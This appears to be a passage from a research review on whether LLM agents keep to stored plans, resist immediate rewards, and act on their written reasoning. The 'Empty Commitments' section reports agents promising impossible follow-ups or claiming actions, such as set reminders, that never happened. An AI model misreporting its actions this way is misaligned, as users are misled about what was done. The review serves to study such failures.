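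In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) asked models the same question more than once. The questions were dilemmas, written in Korean, about what a student should do. The model first sorted the information into facts, assumptions and emotional signals, then chose an action and gave a reason. In one condition, the model had this whole record in its context when it made a second attempt.

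Among 19 older models, the share of decisions that changed when the record was present ranged from 1 to 85 per cent. Among 12 newer models, carrying the record forward reduced the average share from 38.5 to 6.9 per cent, and six models never changed their decision. Sampling noise explains little of the switching, because a model given the same record repeatedly nearly always chose the same action. Lee and Park suggest that some models treat the record as a new problem to solve, or as a draft to improve.

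The record contained the earlier decision, so a newer model could have been consistent just by copying it. The study measures only whether decisions stay the same, not whether they are good, so a newer model may keep to a bad stored plan as readily as to a good one.

### Asking the agent to commit

A developer can also tell the agent to stick to its plan. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tested such a prompt on Llama-3.1-70B, which answered 100 questions by searching for documents. After three steps, some runs received an instruction to state a strategy, follow it and not start over. Others received a neutral passage of the same length or nothing. Each question had ten runs per condition, and the main measure was how much the number of steps varied across those ten runs.

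| | Variation in steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral passage | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Commitment prompt | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The commitment prompt reduced variation by 28 per cent compared with the neutral passage. Part of that difference may be due to the neutral passage itself, since interrupting the agent with irrelevant text may have made its behaviour less regular. Compared with the standard agent, the reduction was 15 per cent and not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.088).

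Commitment did not favour correct answers either. Of the 89 questions that the standard agent consistently got right, 88 stayed consistently right under the prompt, and all four that it consistently got wrong stayed wrong. Mehta and Datta advise against general use of the prompt because it can reinforce a mistaken interpretation. They also did not check whether each agent followed its declared strategy. Ten runs could take the same number of steps while all departing from their strategies, so the result provides little evidence about whether agents keep to their plans.

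### Promises that nothing can carry out

Sometimes the agent has no later choice to make because nothing will run it again. A chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" cannot do so if it runs only when the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an empty commitment. Unlike a broken promise, it is impossible to keep from the start, so a developer can detect it by comparing a single reply with the agent's tools.

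The researchers sent 293 requests for later action to agents with different tools. When four open-weight models had no tools and no information about when they would run again, 45.9 per cent of their replies either promised something impossible or reported an action that had never happened, such as setting a reminder. The automatic checker wrongly counted some replies as failures, but the corrected rate was still at least 31.5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 per cent of replies, though it also served as the judge.

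Giving an agent a scheduler makes its promise possible but does not ensure that it uses the scheduler. The open-weight models made 7.6 per cent of such promises without scheduling anything, compared with 1.2 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol. Tang and colleagues tried three remedies:

| Remedy | Change in failures, no tools | Change in failures, scheduler | Change in wrongly refused requests, scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
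| State when the agent can run | −20.9 points | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct it to schedule or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check replies and rewrite the faulty ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting removes the false promise but does not schedule the action, so the user learns the truth and still has no reminder.

If the office agent says on Monday that it will order the workstation on Friday, but nothing starts the agent on Friday, the budget will go unspent. This is a plan-execution gap, but the agent made no choice then. An experimenter should record it as a missing observation, because counting it as patience or impatience would distort the results.

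### What should a stored plan contain?

A stored plan does not force the agent to follow it, unlike the programs that enforced plans in the studies described earlier. It can only supply what the agent needs in order to make the choice again. For the office agent, a useful note might read:

*Save the budget for the workstation, available Friday. The monitor is available Wednesday, but the budget covers only one and the workstation is more useful (see the company's message of Monday). Do not buy the monitor unless the workstation is delayed or withdrawn, its price exceeds the budget, or the company changes its instructions. Status: pending. Next run: Friday, 9 a.m.*

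None of these studies tested such a note while a smaller reward was available, so even the advice with experimental support relies on evidence from other kinds of task.

| Part of the note | Basis |
|---|---|
| The options and their dates | Inference. In the cooking games of Shen and Li, naming the kinds of fact to keep helped, but those facts were not options or dates. |
| The reason for the choice | Inference. It should help a later run judge whether the plan still makes sense. |
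| A link to the original request | Tested on delayed tasks. Removing such links lowered the scores of Bei and colleagues' system. |
| An instruction not to buy the monitor | Inference. The prospective-memory tests ask agents to act, not to hold back. |
| Conditions for revision | Inference. The cancelled insurance call shows why they matter, but nobody compared notes with and without them. |
| Whether the plan is still pending | Tested on delayed tasks. Keeping completed one-off intentions open raised false alarms in two Claude models. |
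| A scheduled next run | Necessary if nobody else will start the agent. Writing the time in a note does not schedule anything. |

Telling an agent when it may revise its plan is safer than giving it a general order to commit, which gives it no way to tell good reasons for changing course from bad ones. The conditions should refer to events the agent can check, such as a new delivery date. A vague condition like "unless something better comes up" would permit buying the monitor on Wednesday. The agent should also write the note on Monday, before it has done much work, because an agent that has already drifted from its plan may write notes that lead their readers to drift too.

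Such a note would also make a departure from the plan easier to interpret. If the agent cites the note in its reasoning but buys the monitor anyway, and no condition for revision holds, it has overridden the plan. The controlled test described earlier can then show whether it did so because the monitor was available immediately.

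## Does reflecting before the choice make agents more patient?

A note can remind an agent of its plan, but the agent still has to consider that plan when the smaller reward is available. A developer can encourage this with a reflection step, in which the agent must reason or question itself before it acts. On Wednesday, for example, the harness might make the office agent write down what it had planned and what it would give up by buying the monitor.

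Reflecting before the choice should help an agent that would otherwise have overlooked its plan, because writing about Friday makes the agent consider the workstation again when it compares its options. Like looking further ahead, reflection should help a short-sighted agent more than a present-biased one. It cannot restore a plan that is no longer in the context, though it might lead the agent to open its notes.

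Reflection could also make agents less patient. An agent that is waiting has already decided to wait, and each reflection gives it another chance to change that decision. Models learned to write from people's writing, so an agent that reflects on a treat may write about temptation as people do and then act accordingly. In people, the effect of reflection depends on what they think about. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* recounts that children in the early marshmallow experiments waited less when they thought about the treat's taste, and longer when they thought about its shape or had a distraction.

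### When agents had to question themselves

Both marshmallow studies of language-model agents tested a reflection step. The agents could use a tool to ask themselves up to three questions per minute. In one run, GPT-4o-mini asked itself, "What would be the appropriate strategy?" The prompt told half of the agents that they "MUST" use tools to validate their decisions and the other half that they "MAY".

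Required questions multiplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's odds of eating at each step by 1.42 (95 per cent interval 1.35 to 1.50), although Manakina and colleagues had expected stricter instructions to help agents hold out. For an agent with a 1 per cent chance of eating at each step, this increase would lower the chance of lasting 20 steps from 82 to 75 per cent. The actual difference was smaller because the personas had already made most agents very likely either to wait or to eat.

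| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Questions optional | Questions required |
|---|---|---|
| Ate at the first decision | 11.4% | 13.6% |
| Ate at any step | 22.3% | 25.8% |
| Waited to the end | 77.6% | 74.1% |

Nearly two-thirds of the difference arose at the first decision, when the agent had no earlier decision to reconsider. Among the agents that waited at the first decision, 14.1 per cent later ate when questions were required, compared with 12.3 per cent when they were optional. Repeatedly reconsidering the decision can therefore explain only a minor part of the effect.

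Across eight models, the odds ratio was only 1.10. Gemini accounts for about a third of the study's failures, so if the total includes its earlier runs, they could explain most or all of the increase. The other seven models may have shown no effect on average.

Neither study compared reflection with no reflection, since every agent wrote a thought before each answer and could ask questions. The instruction may also have implied that the agent's decision was doubtful. The agents also had no plan to recall, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of a reflection step that reminds an agent of its plan.

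Manakina and colleagues suggest that the questions drew attention to the temptation, and the later paper compares this to children thinking about the taste. The agents' own explanations don't fit that account well, because the questions seem to have produced more arguments for eating rather than more talk of craving. When questions were required, the share of failures that agents attributed to impulse fell from 39.4 to 35.6 per cent, while the share attributed to costs and benefits rose from 32.6 to 36.1 per cent. An odds ratio of 1.10 implies at most about 10 per cent more failures, so the number of failures attributed to impulse probably did not rise.

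### What agents wrote before they ate

These explanations come from the last thought each agent wrote before eating. Two of the researchers derived seven categories from 100 of these texts, and Gemini 3.0 Flash sorted all 14,025. Among the texts that fitted a category, 37.4 per cent mainly expressed impulse or craving, 34.4 per cent weighed costs and benefits, 12.8 per cent were about rules or self-control, and 10.6 per cent were about fatigue. Cost-benefit reasoning and fatigue both became more common late in the wait, with cost-benefit reasoning rising to 42.4 per cent in the last minutes.

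The overall shares depend heavily on which models failed most. Gemini, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B wrote about 78 per cent of the impulsive explanations. Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen3-235B failed much less often, and about 70 per cent of their explanations weighed costs and benefits. The researchers classified only the thoughts of agents that ate, so we can't tell from these figures whether weighing costs and benefits helps an agent wait. Agents that waited may have written about craving just as often.

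The researchers also report that contradictions were more common in texts with denser reasoning. They measured density as the number of linking words, such as "because", "if" and "but", per 100 words, and recorded a contradiction when a text favoured both waiting and eating. The contradiction rate was 0.43 per cent in the quarter of texts with the lowest density, 1.54 and 1.15 per cent in the next two quarters, and 1.89 per cent in the quarter with the highest density.

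The correlation between linking words and contradictions is tiny, at 0.04. Even in the quarter of texts with the most linking words, over 98 per cent contained no contradiction. The two measures also overlap, since the "but" in "I should wait, but I'll eat now" counts as a linking word and the sentence counts as a contradiction, although it is an ordinary way to describe giving in. Differences between models matter too. Devstral Small wrote 9 per cent of the texts but nearly a third of the contradictory ones, while Llama used the most linking words and contradicted itself about as often as average. Because all of these agents ate, the figures cannot show that reasoning made any of them give in.

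### Reasoning before a choice about money

Single-question tests compare answers with and without written reasoning more directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues had two small Qwen3 models answer the Kirby questionnaire immediately or after writing a short rationale. They again looked for the later payment at which each answer switched.

| Model and condition | Questions with a switching point | Median k | Mean k |
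|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, answer only | 26 of 27 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-4B, rationale first | 10 of 27 | 0.037 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B, answer only | 8 of 27 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-8B, rationale first | 12 of 27 | 0.046 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin user, answer only | 9 of 27 | 0.002 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin user, rationale first | 13 of 27 | 0.012 | 0.051 |

Writing a rationale made the 4B model much less patient. On many questions it now took the immediate payment no matter how large the later one became. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, which implies a k of at least 2.7 per day, over ten times the highest rate the questionnaire can measure. The model repeatedly wrote that money today gives "immediate access", and it cited possible inflation as a reason to refuse $85 in a week. Its mean k fell only because the average excludes questions without a switching point.

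Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the 8B model as paradoxically patient when it reasoned first, but this was mainly true when it played a heroin user. In that role it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions and wrote, "Delaying gratification might help me stay focused on my recovery." It also agreed to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately. Yet on the questions with a switching point, even this persona had a higher k when it reasoned first. Without the persona, reasoning first barely changed the model's mean k.

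The heroin patients in the original human study discounted about twice as steeply as the control group. The model seems to have reproduced how people talk about recovery rather than how those patients chose. Learned language about self-control can therefore make a model look either patient or impulsive.

Models trained to reason at length provide limited support for the idea that reflection makes agents more patient. In the test by Mazyaki and colleagues, the two reasoning models that followed instructions about patience also favoured later payments when answering as AI decision-makers. However, these models differ from the others in more than their reasoning. Tak and colleagues also found that switching thinking on did not reliably make a model's trade-offs between money and delay orderly.

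### Do the written reasons produce the choice?

In some cases, reflecting before the choice clearly does not make agents more patient. Playing the role of a heroin user, Qwen3-4B chose $47 immediately over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later payment was $925. Its rationales for both choices argued for taking the money now, in almost the same words.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used poker to find where such gaps arise, between a model's reasoning and its stated decision or between that decision and its action. When models had to state their decision on a separate line, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted differently in only 0.7 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4 per cent. A program that inferred Haiku's decision from phrases in its reasoning reported a mismatch in 26.4 per cent of cases, largely because the reasoning also mentioned moves the model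 rejected. The contradiction count in the marshmallow study also relies on phrases, so it could include similar false alarms.

The link between the reasoning and the stated decision was weaker. In another test, Haiku wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even, and a rule for choosing a move. It then broke its own rule in 11.3 per cent of complete responses, compared with 3.1 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner. In one hand, it estimated a 42 per cent chance of winning and needed only 16.7 per cent to break even. Under its rule, it should have raised, but it matched the bet, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Of its 218 errors of this kind, 217 were too cautious. In a follow-up run, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions.

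The office agent could make a similar error by writing that the workstation is worth the wait and then buying the monitor because it is the safe option. In Wang's study, stated decisions closely matched actions, but the two were only lines apart in a single response. The office agent does two days of work between Monday's plan and Wednesday's purchase, so the same match may not hold.

A model may also settle on a choice before it writes any reasons. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a tool. They tested two small reasoning models, using activity from before the model had written anything. Given one case that ended in tool use and one that did not, the classifiers ranked the tool-use case higher over 90 per cent of the time. The classifiers may have succeeded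 partly by recognising which questions need a tool.

The researchers then altered the models' internal activity to steer them towards or away from using a tool. At the strongest setting, between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions changed when the models reasoned first, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. When a user asked for a song, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it had only a volume control. Under steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. Qwen was easier to steer with thinking on than off. But the steering continued while the model reasoned and answered, so the experiment doesn't show that the early leaning alone determined the outcome.

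Other evidence suggests that reasoning can shape the choice. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid with a key and a locked door. They cut off its reasoning at many points and made it choose one of four moves immediately. The probability of its eventual move rose from 0.35 early on, not far above chance, to 0.92 by the last quarter of the reasoning. The preferred move changed six times on average, sometimes for the worse, before settling about halfway through. When the researchers inserted reasoning from another decision, the model's choice followed the inserted text. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies when a model should intervene, likewise found that the decision became readable from the model's activity mainly near the end of its reasoning.

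A reflection step can change what an agent does, but the reasons the agent writes are weak evidence of why it acted. Longer reasoning may also add little, since about half of the reasoning in the grid task came after the agent's preferred move had stopped changing.

Training may do more than prompting to make models act on their reasoning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), models often favoured greedy choices and failed to act on what they knew. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning narrowed this "knowing-doing gap" in simple gambling games and noughts and crosses. None of those tasks tested whether the models would wait for a delayed reward.

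### Lessons carried into the next run

An agent can also reflect between runs. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, an agent writes a criticism of its failed attempt and reads it before trying again. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), this method solved 91 per cent of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4 without reflection. Programming suits the method because a failed test usually means that the code is wrong, whereas a sound decision to wait can still turn out badly.

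Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether a lesson written after bad luck can mislead an agent. In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent could use one of two tools, the better with a recorded success rate of 80 to 93 per cent and the other with 50 to 70 per cent. A scripted earlier run used the better tool and failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a new session of the same model then read the lesson, the full record of both tools and the result of the last run before choosing a tool.

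Averaged over 11 current models, the new session chose the worse tool in 11.6 per cent of cases. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, it did so in only 0.4 per cent, although the record and the last result were the same. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after such a failure. One of Opus's lessons read, "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)."

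Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. One was an instruction to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand. The other used the same neutral wording after success and failure, and allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change. The table includes the six models that the lessons misled most clearly.

| Chose the worse tool after a chance failure | Ordinary lesson | Judge by prior information | Neutral wording | Irrelevant note |
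|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Most of the effect came from tasks whose records did not state that failures were independent. In those tasks, a recent failure could reasonably suggest a new fault, so switching tools was not always a clear mistake. A lucky success by the worse tool had almost no effect. The new session then chose that tool in 0.4 per cent of cases with the lesson and 0.3 per cent with the irrelevant note.

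This asymmetry could make an agent less patient over many runs. Suppose the 100 is certain and the 120 arrives nine times in ten, so that waiting is worth 108 on average. Waiting is the better policy for an agent that doesn't discount, but it fails in one run out of ten, and taking the 100 never fails. An agent that writes lessons only after failures would therefore write lessons only against waiting. If it acted on one, it would stop seeing runs in which the 120 arrives. Du calls this kind of problem self-reinforcing error and describes a partial remedy, which is to make the agent cite specific evidence for each lesson.

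That is an inference, because Nakayashiki's agents chose between tools that cost the same and involved no delay. Each agent read only one lesson, and read it only once. The experiment also didn't include a tool that had really become unreliable, so the improved instructions might also discourage an agent from learning that a supplier no longer delivers on time.

### Testing reflection in current reasoning models

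Leading models now reason at length before they act, but none of these studies varied that reasoning while a model had a declared plan and could take a smaller reward immediately. The marshmallow studies used small or older models, and the Kirby results come from two small models writing brief rationales. Nakayashiki's models are current, but the choices they faced involved no waiting.

The 100-or-120 test could fill this gap. At step 10, the experimenter would copy the same context many times and add a different instruction to each set of copies:

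- restate both rewards and their dates
- restate the plan and the reason for it
- ask any question about the decision
- read an irrelevant passage of similar length.

If restating the rewards helped, the agent had probably been looking only one step ahead. If only restating the plan helped, the agent had probably overlooked it, or it might be copying what it had just written. Inserting a false plan, the control suggested earlier, would check for copying. Asking the general question would show whether reopening the decision does harm, and the irrelevant passage would control for the extra text. The experimenter should repeat all four conditions with both rewards still distant, because an instruction that increases waiting equally in both cases does not specifically counter the pull of an immediate reward.

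The experimenter should also save the reasoning of agents that wait, and use Okcu and colleagues' method of forcing a choice at intermediate points in the reasoning. If an agent favoured the 120 when it began reasoning and the 100 by the end, and copies that answered without reasoning usually waited, then reflection probably made it abandon its plan.
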